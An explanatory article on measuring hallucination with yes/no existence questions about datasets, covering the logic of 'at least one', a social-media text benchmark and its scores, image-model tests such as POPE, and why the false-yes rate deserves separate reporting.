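# Hallucination in existence questions about datasets

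## What an existence question asks of a dataset

An existence question is a yes/no question about whether a dataset contains at least one item with a given label. Researchers ask large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, these questions partly to measure hallucination, the models' tendency to state things that have no basis. For example, a researcher might paste ten short posts into a model's prompt and ask whether any of them expresses anger.

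1. Finished the marathon! Legs like jelly, can't stop smiling.
2. Does anyone know if the library opens on Sundays?
3. Missing my grandmother a lot today.
4. New phone arrives tomorrow.
5. Oh great, rain again.
6. That ending. I did not see it coming.
7. Third time this week the bus has driven straight past my stop. I am furious.
8. Soup for dinner.
9. Nervous about Friday's results.
10. Happy birthday to my favourite sister.

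Each post is an *item*, one unit of the dataset. "Anger" is a *label*, a category that human annotators may assign to an item, and a post can have one label, several or none. Here the annotators assign "anger" only to post 7. The researcher shows the model the posts without their labels and uses the labels to compute the *answer key*, the correct answer. The key is "yes", and post 7 is the *supporting item*, the one that proves it. If the researcher replaces post 7 with "The bus was on time today", anger becomes an *absent label* and the key changes to "no", although the other nine posts are unchanged.

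The key and the model's answer can combine in four ways:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one item carries the label | correct yes | false no |
| No item carries the label | false yes | correct no |

The anger question comes from *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados, 2026), a benchmark built on social media posts. The stated purpose of its existence questions is "explicitly assessing hallucination". The model may reply only "yes" or "no", so a program can mark the answers without judging free text.

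### What each answer takes to prove

Here xᵢ is the statement that post i carries the label, for i from 1 to 10. "Yes" is true exactly when at least one xᵢ is true, written ∃i xᵢ. "No" is the negation, so it is true exactly when every xᵢ is false. A "no" about ten posts therefore combines ten claims, one about each post, and is wrong if any of them is wrong.

Computer scientists can measure this difference by the size of a certificate, which Beals, Buhrman and colleagues define in *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* as a set of input values that settles a function's output whatever the remaining values are. Their example is the OR function, which returns 1 if at least one of its N inputs is 1. A single input of 1 certifies the output 1, but certifying the output 0 takes all N inputs. In the example above, the seventh post is enough to show that "yes" is right. If the bus is on time instead,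 nine posts are not enough to show that the answer is "no", since the tenth could be the angry one. With 1,000 posts, the certificate for "yes" is still one post, while the certificate for "no" is all 1,000.

Even when a "yes" has a short proof, finding it can take a long search. Someone who reads the list from the top and stops at the first angry post reads seven posts. If one supporting item sits at a random place among ten, the search takes 5.5 lookups on average and ten in the worst case. With five angry posts at random places, the average drops below two. Beals and colleagues note that any non-quantum algorithm for OR, including one that makes random choices, needs a number of lookups that grows in proportion to N. In practice, therefore, reaching a "yes" is much faster than reaching a "no" when the label is common, but the advantage is much smaller when only one item has the label.

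Database software uses the same asymmetry. In the query language SQL, an EXISTS test returns true if a search finds at least one row. According to *Subquery Expressions*, a page in the manual for the widely used database program PostgreSQL, the search generally runs only long enough to determine whether such a row exists. The program can stop at the first match, but it must rule out every candidate before returning false.

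The same manual has a rule for unknown values that is relevant to post 5. When a query tests whether any row satisfies a comparison, and no row does but at least one comparison has no definite result, PostgreSQL returns "null", meaning unknown, rather than false. Post 5, "Oh great, rain again", could be real irritation or a shrug. This doesn't affect the answer while post 7 is in the dataset, because the answer is "yes" either way. Without post 7, the answer depends on post 5. A model that may reply only "yes" or "no" cannot answer "unknown", so to justify a "no" it would have to resolve every doubtful item.

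All of this concerns what justifies an answer, not what a language model does internally. The model receives the whole prompt and produces a word. Nothing in the format requires it to check each post, so it can produce a correct "no" by luck.

The wording of a question can reverse which answer requires checking every entry. Shi and colleagues also classify "Is every entry in the dataset hateful?" as an existence question, but one harmless post proves "no", and "yes" requires a full check. Under the definition used here, it is not an existence question, and a wrong "yes" does not report a label that is absent from the dataset. "Does any entry contain multiple types of hate speech?" is an existence question because a single entry can prove "yes", even though the property is more complicated than anger.

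### Why a false yes counts as hallucination

Researchers disagree about what hallucination means, and much of the disagreement is about what to compare the output with. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) trace the term's history in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. In early work on text generation, it meant output unfaithful to a source given to the model. Later work also uses it for false statements about the real world and output that conflicts with instructions.

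*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of error. Output that contradicts the input, or is not supported by it, is *intrinsic* hallucination. Output inconsistent with the model's training data is *extrinsic* hallucination. Output that conflicts with the facts of the world is a failure of *factuality*, which the paper does not class as hallucination. In one example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where the Games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though the Games did take place there. In another example, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Games. That answer was out of date by the end of 2024, but it is not counted as hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

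A false "yes" is the same kind of error as the Mars case. The posts are the supplied source, so if none of them has the anger label, the text doesn't support "yes". This is true even if people on social media are often angry, or the person who wrote these posts was furious the week before.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts an older version of the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction, in which intrinsic hallucinations contradict a source and extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it. For most texts, these are separate cases. For example, a news article about a company's earnings may neither support nor refute the claim that the company's chief executive is married. But an existence question is only about what the dataset contains, so if no item supports the answer "yes", the dataset refutes it.

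*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to make such choices explicit. It gives the example of a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination, while one who studies general-knowledge questions might not. The paper proposes that each evaluation specify three things: a reference world that fixes what is true, a view (the part of that world the model can see), and a policy for conflicts between sources. For the ten posts, the reference world is the posts together with the annotators' labels, the view is the posts alone, and the policy is that the posts override anything the model learned elsewhere. Because the model never sees the labels, it may give a false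 "yes" after judging that post 5 expresses anger when the annotators did not, and a bare "yes" does not distinguish this from an answer with no basis in the posts.

A false no is better described as an oversight, because the supporting item is in the prompt and the model misses it. Medical researchers make a similar distinction. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of machine-written discharge instructions for hospital patients, defines hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails, and omission as the absence of important information that the text does contain. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of written comments on AI summaries of patient charts. Where the summaries were inaccurate, the physicians reported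 missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, which the study equates with errors of commission.

This line is a convention, and not everyone would draw it. Liu and colleagues count output as hallucinated if it implies at least one claim that is false in the reference world. "No post expresses anger" is false when post 7 in the prompt expresses anger, so their definition includes the false no. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for confident incorrect answers, but "confident" means only that the model expresses no uncertainty, so a bare false "no" also qualifies. Whatever the two errors are called, there is good reason to count them separately. A model that answers "yes" to everything never gives a false no, for example, and a single total of wrong answers would hide that bias.

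### Two questions that sound alike

The answer to an existence question about a dataset depends on what the dataset contains, whether or not the thing exists in the world. If someone in the dataset has posted about a unicorn, the correct answer to "Does the dataset contain posts about unicorns?" is "yes", while the correct answer to a question about anger may be "no" even though anger exists. Existence questions in other settings are often about the world. Bang and colleagues, for example, test whether models make up descriptions of invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse. No document comes with the request, so the model has to recognise that it has no information about the shop, and the good response is to decline.

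The other neighbouring problem is membership inference, which means determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes it as a classification task known to be difficult. A scoring function assigns the text a number, commonly based on how well the model predicts its words, and a text that reaches a chosen threshold counts as a member. An outside auditor answers the question by examining the model, and usually cannot look the answer up. Developers of leading models rarely disclose what they trained on, as *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out, and those who offer a model only through an online interface typically let the auditor see only its generated text.

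Nothing hidden has to be inferred about the ten posts, because the whole dataset is in the prompt. The two questions are related in one way. Shi and colleagues took their posts from public collections, and they acknowledge a risk of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the same material in training. This could help a model answer correctly, but it does not change the correct answer.

### The chance of at least one

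The probability of "at least one" is also easiest to calculate from the probability of "none". In *The Chevalier*, Madden (2002) describes the Chevalier de Méré, a 17th-century French gambler who bet that he would throw at least one six in four rolls of a die. He added four chances of 1/6 and put his probability of winning at 2/3. This method is wrong, because it would also make a six certain in six rolls.

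Four rolls have 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 equally likely outcomes. The Chevalier loses only if no roll is a six, which happens in 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 of them. His chance of losing is therefore 625/1,296, about 48.23%, and his chance of winning is 671/1,296, about 51.77%. The bet was still in his favour, but by much less than he thought.

The general rule follows in the same way. If something happens with chance q on each of N independent tries, it fails to happen on any one try with chance 1 − q, and it fails on all N tries with chance (1 − q)^N. The chance that it happens at least once is whatever remains:

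1 − (1 − q)^N

For a six on a fair die, q is 1/6. The chance of at least one six is about 17% with one roll, 52% with four, 84% with ten and 97% with twenty. Rarer events also become likely with enough tries. A double six has a 1/36 chance on each throw of two dice, but the chance of at least one in 100 throws is about 94%.

If the chance of success differs between tries, the chance of at least one success is still 1 minus the product of the separate chances of failure. This holds only if the tries are independent. If someone rolls a die once and copies the result onto ten slips of paper, the chance that at least one slip shows a six is still 1/6, because there was only one roll. Partial dependence falls in between. If five people each roll once and copy their result onto two slips, the ten slips are equivalent to five tries, and the chance of at least one six is about 60%, compared with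 84% for ten separate rolls.

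## A benchmark of existence questions on social media posts, and its results

The anger question belongs to the Text Analytics Evaluation Framework. Shi and colleagues built it from eight Twitter datasets in TweetEval and SuperTweetEval, two public collections that Camacho-Collados had helped create for testing classification programs. They used the labels that annotators had already assigned and added none of their own.

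The datasets form three groups. In the single-label group, each post has exactly one label. In the multi-label group, a post can have several, so a tweet can be labelled both sad and angry. In the targeted group, each post comes with a target, such as a film or a political issue, and the label records the attitude expressed towards it.

| Group | What annotators judged | Possible labels | Existence questions |
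|---|---|---|---|
| Single-label | Sentiment | positive, negative, neutral | 7 |
| Single-label | Hate speech | hateful, not hateful | 10 |
| Single-label | Offensive language | offensive, not offensive | 9 |
| Single-label | Type of hate speech | seven types, such as race and religion, plus "not hate" | 9 |
| Multi-label | Emotion | anger, disgust, joy and others | 10 |
| Multi-label | Topic | nineteen topics, such as gaming and music | 10 |
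| Targeted | Sentiment towards a target | positive, negative, neutral | 14 |
| Targeted | Stance on a target | favor, against, none | 14 |

### From labels to questions

Shi and colleagues had a language model draft candidate questions, twenty at a time, and then curated them by hand. Their instructions to the model described four types of question. Existence questions ask about "the presence of specific label data". Comparison questions compare two quantities, for example whether positive posts outnumber negative ones. Count and calculation questions mostly ask for a number or a percentage. Every candidate had to concern the whole dataset, have one unambiguous answer and avoid hypothetical wording such as "if" or "suppose".

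The final set has 470 questions. Of these, 289 are yes-or-no questions, made up of 83 existence questions and 206 comparison questions.

The researchers ask each question about many samples of between 10 and 1,000 posts, drawing three samples from a dataset at each size and removing the labels. A script computes the answer key from the removed labels, so the answer to the same question can change from sample to sample. In one of the paper's examples, 4.8% of the posts are about gaming. If ten posts are drawn at random from a large dataset with that share, the chance that none is about gaming is 0.952^10, or about 61%. With 100 posts, it is below 1%. The answer key for whether a sample contains gaming posts would therefore often be "no" with 10 posts and practically never with 1,000.

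### What the model receives

In the prompt, Shi and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert text analyst, describe the dataset, list the posts one per line and ask a single question. For targeted datasets, each post appears with its target word. They instruct the model to answer only "yes" or "no" and warn that any other format will count as incorrect.

The description of the dataset includes its labels. For the emotion data, it lists eleven emotions, from anger to trust, as types that the dataset covers. This could help a model that has not read the posts carefully, since a large sample probably contains most of them. But ten posts may well lack some of the listed emotions, and a model that takes the description literally could wrongly answer yes when asked about one of those.

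The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and capped replies at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave the models no tools, so they could not write a program to go through the posts one by one. These limits are severe for an existence question, since a person confirming that none of 1,000 tweets expresses disgust would probably want to make notes.

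Between 93.7% and 96.7% of the replies to yes/no questions were valid, depending on the dataset. The strict scoring gives an invalid reply the worst possible score, so a few percent of the replies lowered the results without making any claim about a label.

### Scores on existence questions

The benchmark tests eleven models. Three of them, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Grok-4.1-Fast, are closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The other eight, from the Qwen and LLaMA families, are open-weight models, which anyone can download. These eight range from 3 billion to 397 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

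Shi and colleagues score yes/no answers with macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for "yes" and another for "no". An F1 score runs from 0 to 1. The score for "yes" is high only if most of the model's yeses are correct and the model also says "yes" to most of the questions where it should. A program that answers "yes" to everything, on a set where half the keys are "yes", gets 0.67 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its macro-F1 is 0.33. The models' averages were as follows:

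| Question type and models | Single-label | Multi-label | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, closed | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.799 |
| Existence, open-weight | 0.787 | 0.753 | 0.726 |
| Comparison, closed | 0.553 | 0.680 | 0.552 |
| Comparison, open-weight | 0.492 | 0.553 | 0.530 |

Scores are 0.19 to 0.33 higher on existence questions than on comparison questions in every column. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop on comparison questions to the extra logical step of relating one group of posts to another. One would expect a gap from the definitions alone, because a single supporting item is enough to answer "yes" to an existence question, while a model asked whether positive posts outnumber negative ones needs at least a rough count of both, and an exact count if the two are close.

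Both groups of models have their lowest existence scores on targeted datasets. In these datasets, the model has to match both a label and its target, because a post that is hostile to one target isn't evidence of hostility to another. Scores drop much less from single-label to multi-label data, by 0.014 for closed models and 0.034 for open-weight ones.

The closed models' lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the open-weight average includes several small models and the researchers ran the local ones in a compressed form to save memory. On the scores that combine existence and comparison questions, a model from the Qwen 3.5 family came first on five of the eight datasets. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3-4B, however, scored 0.230 on types of hate speech, below the 0.347 it would have earned by giving the same answer every time.

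### Dataset size, prompting and temperature

Shi and colleagues also varied the test conditions, but they report these results for all yes/no questions together. Since 71% of those are comparison questions, the results are only weak evidence about existence questions.

Most models did best with 10 to 50 posts. As the samples grew towards 1,000, scores on yes/no questions fell only slightly for the closed models and the largest open-weight models, but collapsed for the other open-weight models. A larger sample gives the model more to read, which should make errors more likely, but fewer labels are absent, so existence questions offer fewer opportunities for a false yes. A model could hold a steady score at 1,000 posts partly because "yes" is the right answer to nearly every question about whether a label is present.

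For the prompting test, the researchers sampled 120 questions and tried three versions of the prompt. Removing the description of the dataset left the closed models' score at 0.673 but lowered the open-weight models' score from 0.690 to 0.641. Adding one worked example raised the closed models to 0.711 and the open-weight models to 0.740. The description lists the labels, so it would be useful to know how it affects existence questions alone. If it makes a model more likely to answer "yes" in general, it will produce more correct yeses and more false ones, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

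Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had little effect on the scores. Shi and colleagues ran three models at four temperatures from 0.01 to 1.00, and none of the scores changed by more than 0.03. They used 0.01 for the main experiments, partly to minimise hallucination, but this seems to have made little difference, at least for yes/no questions as a whole. Random choice between "yes" and "no" is therefore not the main cause of the wrong answers.

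### Which questions count as "existence"

The existence category is broader than its name suggests, since it includes questions about every entry, such as "Is every entry in the dataset hateful?" and "Does every single entry express at least two emotions?" The correct answer to both is "no" in the paper's examples. A wrong "yes" to the first question does not invent a label.

Shi and colleagues do not state how many of the 83 questions have this form, but the label sets give some indication. The hate speech dataset has ten existence questions and only two labels. If a sample contains both hateful and harmless posts, no label is absent, so the correct answer is "yes" both to "Does the dataset contain hateful entries?" and to the same question about harmless entries. Any question whose correct answer is "no" must then be of a different kind, such as one about every entry.

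The same applies to the nine questions about offensive language. In one of the paper's examples, 33.1% of the posts are offensive. At that rate, only about 2% of random samples as small as ten posts would contain no offensive post. These two datasets account for 19 of the 83 existence questions, and can help very little in measuring how often a model wrongly answers yes when a label is absent.

"Does any entry contain multiple types of hate speech?" has a different difficulty. Shi and colleagues class this dataset as single-label, and if annotations allow one type per post, the key is "no" for every possible sample. A tweet that attacks people for both their race and their religion would not change it. A model that answers "yes" after finding such a tweet gets the same mark as one that made it up. (Emotion labels raise disputes of their own about what counts as absent.)

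Four of the printed examples are existence questions, which ask whether the data include offensive entries, negative entries, neutral entries about the film *Sharknado*, or entries about both music and celebrity culture. The answer key gives "yes" for all four. These examples were chosen to illustrate the benchmark and may not be typical. But if the full set resembles them, much of the "no" half of the F1 score comes from questions about whether something is true of every entry, where a "no" is easy to prove.

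Other research suggests that the difference matters for accuracy. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) compares asking a model to find any sequence in a long text that meets a condition with asking it to find all such sequences. The text contains exactly one in both cases, so the correct output is the same, but a model asked for all of them must also establish that nothing else qualifies. Most models did worse when asked for all. One dropped from 91% to 20% and another from 93% to 59%, though a third dropped only from 95% to 93%. Anthropic's Opus improved, but only because all its errors when asked for any sequence were refusals to answer.

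Ruling out every other sequence is the same kind of work as justifying a "no" about an absent label. The models had to produce the sequence rather than answer yes or no, but the result is still a reason to score the two kinds of "no" separately.

### The disgust example

For a few questions, Shi and colleagues let the models add a brief explanation, which can reveal what a bare "no" conceals. One of these questions, shown in an appendix to their paper, asked whether more entries expressed disgust than any other single emotion. The answer key says "no", and all three models shown answered "no".

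Grok-4.1-Fast and Qwen-3.5-397B disagree about how many entries express disgust. Grok-4.1-Fast counted at most two, citing a "dreadful" kit and someone's hatred of advertisements for medicines, compared with about 18 entries with joy and seven with anger. Qwen-3.5-397B found no entry that explicitly expresses disgust and noted that the hashtag "#disgust" does not appear. Both counts support the answer "no" because they are below Grok-4.1-Fast's count for joy.

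If the question had been "Does the dataset contain entries expressing disgust?", Qwen would have to answer "no" to be consistent with its own account. Grok would probably answer "yes", although its "at most" would also allow a "no". If they disagreed, one of them would be wrong, but a reader could not tell which. The correct answer depends on whether annotators labelled any posts with disgust, and the appendix does not give that number.

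The third explanation, from LLaMA-3.3-70B, is in some ways the most worrying. It states that the data contain various emotions and lists eleven, including disgust. The researchers' description of the dataset lists the same eleven in the same order. The explanation cites no post for any of them. The model may have read the posts and then copied the list, but the explanation is also consistent with the model treating the label set as evidence of what the sample contains.

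Another example in the appendix shows the opposite error. The question was how many entries contain at least four different emotions, and the reference answer is two. Grok answered two and identified the entries by number, Qwen answered one and quoted it, and LLaMA answered zero. If the question had been whether any such entries exist, LLaMA's answer would have been a false no. Grok's answer is the most useful to a researcher, who can look up the two entries and judge whether they support it.

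Explanations are limited as evidence because a model writes them after its answer, and they may not describe how it reached that answer. When asked what percentage of entries express at least two emotions, Grok calculated 23 out of 50, or 46%. The answer key had 84%, and Shi and colleagues note that Grok had invented the total of 50 entries. Qwen put the total at 30. Both models stated falsehoods about the supplied data, which is the kind of hallucination the benchmark is meant to assess, and a yes/no reply would not have revealed either one.

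### The missing false-yes rate

Shi and colleagues present existence questions as their test of hallucination, but they do not report the false-yes rate, which is how often a model claims that an absent label is present. They report F1 scores, which combine false yeses with false noes. A model with an existence score of 0.887 could therefore be making mostly either kind of error.

Calculating the rate requires knowing how many existence questions have the key "no". The paper breaks down the questions by type and answer format but does not give this number. The scores for constant answers allow a partial reconstruction. If a program always gives the same answer, and that answer matches a share *p* of the keys, its macro-F1 is *p*/(1 + *p*). The best constant answer scores between 0.333 and 0.347 on the eight datasets, so *p* is between 50% and 53%, and the yes/no questions as a whole seem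 to be close to evenly balanced.

That balance covers both existence and comparison questions, so the 83 existence questions could lean heavily towards "yes" while the 206 comparison questions lean slightly towards "no". For instance, if the correct answer were "yes" for 70 of the existence questions and 75 of the comparison questions, about half of all the answers would be "yes". The "no" part of the existence score would then depend on 13 questions, some of them about every entry.

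The researchers could fix this easily because they already have the answer key and the model's answer for each existence question and sample. They could set aside the questions about every entry, keep those where the label is absent from the sample, and report how often each model answers "yes". A breakdown by sample size would also show whether false yeses become more common as the number of posts grows, which the combined scores cannot show.

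### Results for stronger models

Shi and colleagues tested cheaper models to keep costs down, and say that larger ones may reason better. They also excluded tools, so they describe their results as a likely lower bound on performance. Later and parallel work mostly measures other tasks, but it supports the idea that a model's size and its freedom to reason both affect performance.

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave sixteen models between 2 and 2,000 items and asked mainly for counts, such as the number of positive reviews. They used only items that every model could judge correctly one at a time. Averaged over all tasks and sizes, GPT-5 gave the right total in 81.8% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80.3%. Qwen3-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, was right in 69.4% of cases, compared with 37.9%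 for Qwen3-Instruct, a model of the same size that does not reason first. If reasoning helps similarly with existence questions, the ban on reasoning could explain many of the errors that Shi and colleagues recorded.

*LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussion threads, reports that step-by-step reasoning raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 60.0 to 66.7 and that of GPT-5 from 58.3 to 60.8. But it lowered the average score of the smaller GPT-OSS-120B from 42.0 to 39.9.

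Strong models still had trouble with questions about the distribution of labels in long inputs. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes the synthetic part of that benchmark as not yet saturated by frontier models. When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label next to each item, the scores of four models rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and combining the relevant items rather than in labeling them.

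Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bertsch and colleagues ask existence questions, and the low scores they report do not directly apply to such questions. A model that counts 212 angry posts when there are 215 gets the counting question wrong, but would still be right that anger is present. If there are no angry posts, however, a model that finds even one will wrongly answer yes to the existence question.

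## Choosing absent labels and scoring the answers

A false-yes rate depends on both the model and the absent labels a researcher asks about. If a sample of football posts contains nothing about anger or knitting, a model will probably rule out knitting more easily than anger. Researchers who test image models encountered this problem early, and most of the evidence comes from tests with pictures.

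### Absent objects in pictures

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) test models that give text answers to questions about pictures. Their test, POPE, uses existence questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The picture corresponds to the dataset, and the objects in it correspond to the labels. The photographs come from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators marked objects of 80 kinds.

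Earlier researchers had asked models for captions and counted the objects mentioned that were not in the picture. The result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. For LLaVA, an early image model, 10.5% of the objects named were absent when the prompt requested a "short caption" and 18.8% when it requested a "brief description". Li and colleagues found that scores from yes/no questions varied much less across four wordings. But they tested this on LLaVA, which answered "yes" to almost everything, so the result is weaker evidence of a stable test than it seems. MiniGPT-4, whose answers were more balanced, provides better evidence. It answered "no" about 1,445 objects and mentioned only five of them in its captions.

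The researchers decided which absent objects to ask about by looking at what four models had hallucinated. Between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most common of the 80 kinds. In photos with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables. The two patterns probably overlap, since a very common object appears alongside most other things.

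POPE has three versions based on these findings. The random version picks absent objects at random from whichever of the 80 kinds are missing from the photo. The popular version uses the missing kinds that are most common in the whole collection. The adversarial version uses the missing kinds that most often appear with the objects in the photo, so a photo of a laptop and a keyboard might lead to a question about a mouse.

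Each version has six questions for each of 500 photos, three about present objects and three about absent ones, so "yes" is correct for half of the 3,000 questions. *RePOPE* (2025) notes that the photos and the "yes" questions are the same in all three versions. So if a model does worse on the adversarial version than on the random one, the choice of absent objects is the reason.

Some of the 2023 models did very badly. mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 96.23% of the questions in the random version. Its published scores imply about 1,394 false yeses on 1,500 absent objects, or 93%. Its F1 score was still 68.06 out of 100, barely above the 66.67 that a program would get on this test by always answering "yes".

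InstructBLIP was the best of the 2023 models. The table compares it with Qwen3-VL-32B, one of nine newer models that *To See or To Please* (2026) tested on a smaller POPE set, with 200 questions per version. The percentages are calculated from the published accuracies and yes rates, given that half of the questions are about absent objects.

| Choice of absent objects | InstructBLIP: present objects found | InstructBLIP: false-yes rate | Qwen3-VL-32B: present objects found | Qwen3-VL-32B: false-yes rate |
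|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94% | 16% | 83% | 0% |
| Popular | 94% | 31% | 83% | 7% |
| Adversarial | 93% | 45% | 83% | 20% |

Someone who tested Qwen3-VL-32B only on random objects could conclude that it never invents anything. Harder questions also affect some models much more than others. By the same calculation, Pixtral-12B goes from 22% on random objects to 47% on adversarial ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B goes only from 0% to 2%, although it misses a quarter of the objects that are present.

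Overall POPE scores no longer separate models well. *InternVL3.5* (2025) lists scores of 86.8 for its 1-billion-parameter model, 90.7 for its 241-billion-parameter model and 86.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The previous InternVL generation's 1-billion-parameter model also scored 90.7. Image models still report absent objects, however. *DASH* (2025) reports an average false-yes rate of about 4% on POPE but 51% on a new set of pictures. The DASH researchers searched for pictures that produce false yeses and kept those that misled two models, so 51% is not an estimate for ordinary photos, but it does show how much the choice of questions can change the result.

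Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found something similar by editing the pictures. The seven models they tested had POPE accuracies between 94% and 98%. They then took photos that contained the object in question, used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated, and asked the same question again. The six models in this test still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested the missing object.

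### The same choices with text labels

All three choices have a counterpart in text. For example, a sample of posts from an emotion dataset might include the label anger but not trust, joy or disgust.

- A random choice could be any of the three, for example trust.
- If joy is one of the most common emotions in the full collection, it is the popular choice.
- If annotators often give anger and disgust to the same post, disgust is the adversarial choice.

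It makes sense to count co-occurrence within single posts, because nearly every pair of labels appears in a large sample. Shi and colleagues let the random draw of posts determine which labels are absent.

*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) added a fourth kind of question, about whether an object has a property that belongs to something else in the picture, for example whether a road sign is green when only the tree is. This kind of question also suits datasets where each post has a target. If a sample contains hostile posts about a politician and friendly posts about a film, the question could be whether it contains hostile posts about the film.

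In Pham and Schott's tests, InstructBLIP's accuracy on questions about properties was 72% when the absent properties were chosen at random, 67% when they were frequently co-occurring ones, and 64% when they were taken from another object. The last two kinds of absent property were about equally hard for the other two models tested.

Their results also show that POPE's order of difficulty doesn't always hold. For properties, the popular choice was easier than the random one, with LLaVA's accuracy rising from 67% to 72% and mPLUG-Owl's from 57% to 66%. A researcher who uses the three choices for text would have to measure which is hardest.

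Text labels also overlap in meaning more than objects do. For example, an angry post can express some disgust. An adversarial question about disgust therefore tests both whether the anger misleads the model and whether the model distinguishes the two emotions as the annotators did.

### Absent labels become scarce in large samples

Large random samples rarely lack the labels a researcher prefers to ask about. The table shows the chance that labels of different frequency q are absent from a random sample of N items, using the rule from the Chevalier's dice, (1 − q)^N.

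| Share of posts with the label | Absent from samples of 10 | Absent from samples of 100 | Absent from samples of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If 1% of posts have a label, it will be missing from most samples of 10 posts, but from only about one in 23,000 samples of 1,000 posts. A researcher would have to draw about 2.3 million samples of 1,000 posts to get 100 without the label.

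This makes the correct answer more likely to be "yes" as the sample grows. A program that ignores the posts and always answers "yes" when asked about this label would have an accuracy of about 10% with 10 posts, 63% with 100 and more than 99.99% with 1,000, so it would appear to improve as it gets more to read. The accuracy of a program that always answers "no" would fall instead, which could be mistaken for a weakness with long inputs.

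Shi and colleagues drew random samples that preserved the proportions of labels in the source. The more closely a sample matches those proportions, the more its size determines whether a given label appears. If a label on 1% of posts always received its exact share, every sample of 100 or more posts would contain at least one post with that label.

Researchers can separate the two by asking about labels they know are absent. They would remove every angry post from the collection, draw samples of each size from what remains, and ask whether any post is angry. The correct answer is then "no" for both 10 posts and 1,000. For the matching "yes" questions, they would put angry posts back at random positions. They could add one to each sample, which makes the search harder as samples grow, or keep the share of angry posts constant, which makes large samples easier because finding any one of the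 angry posts is enough.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who include several of POPE's creators, took 500 photos and covered one object in each with a black patch. They asked models whether the object was in the original, and asked the same question about the edited copy. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 95% of the originals and 51% of the copies. The paired questions are useful because a model that answers "yes" to both is evidently not relying on the object itself. Larger models were not reliably better. The false-yes rate on the edited copies was 6% for Qwen2-VL-2B and 36% for Qwen2-VL-72B.

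How researchers remove the object also affects how often a model wrongly says it is present. When Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object's own pixels, which leaves its outline visible, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" in 87% of cases. The figure was 71% when they covered the surrounding rectangle as well and 63% when they replaced the object. Deleting posts from a list leaves no outline, but it can change more than the label under test. If many angry posts also express disgust, removing them also removes much of the disgust.

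### What each score measures

All the usual scores come from four counts. Let *a* be the number of correct yeses, *b* false yeses, *c* false noes and *d* correct noes, assuming every reply is a clear "yes" or "no".

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | a / (a + b) | share of the model's yeses that are correct |
| Recall | a / (a + c) | share of present labels that the model finds |
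| F1 for "yes" | 2a / (2a + b + c) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| F1 for "no" | 2d / (2d + b + c) | the same calculation for the "no" answers |
| Macro-F1 | average of the two F1 scores | equal weight for "yes" and "no" |
| Yes rate | (a + b) / (a + b + c + d) | share of all questions answered "yes" |
| False-yes rate | b / (b + d) | share of absent labels that the model reports as present |

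Only the false-yes rate is calculated entirely from questions about absent labels. Some papers instead report the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the false-yes rate.

Two imaginary models show how much a combined score can conceal. Both answer 100 questions, of which 90 have the key "yes" and 10 have the key "no". Model A finds 98% of the present labels and has a false-yes rate of 40%. Model B finds 90% of the present labels and never gives a false yes. The last column is a program that always answers "yes". (Model A's fractional counts are averages over repeated tests.)

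| | Model A | Model B | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yeses | 88.2 | 81 | 90 |
| False yeses | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| False noes | 1.8 | 9 | 0 |
| Correct noes | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| F1 for "yes" | 0.968 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| F1 for "no" | 0.674 | 0.690 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.474 |
| Yes rate | 92.2% | 81% | 100% |
| False-yes rate | 40% | 0% | 100% |

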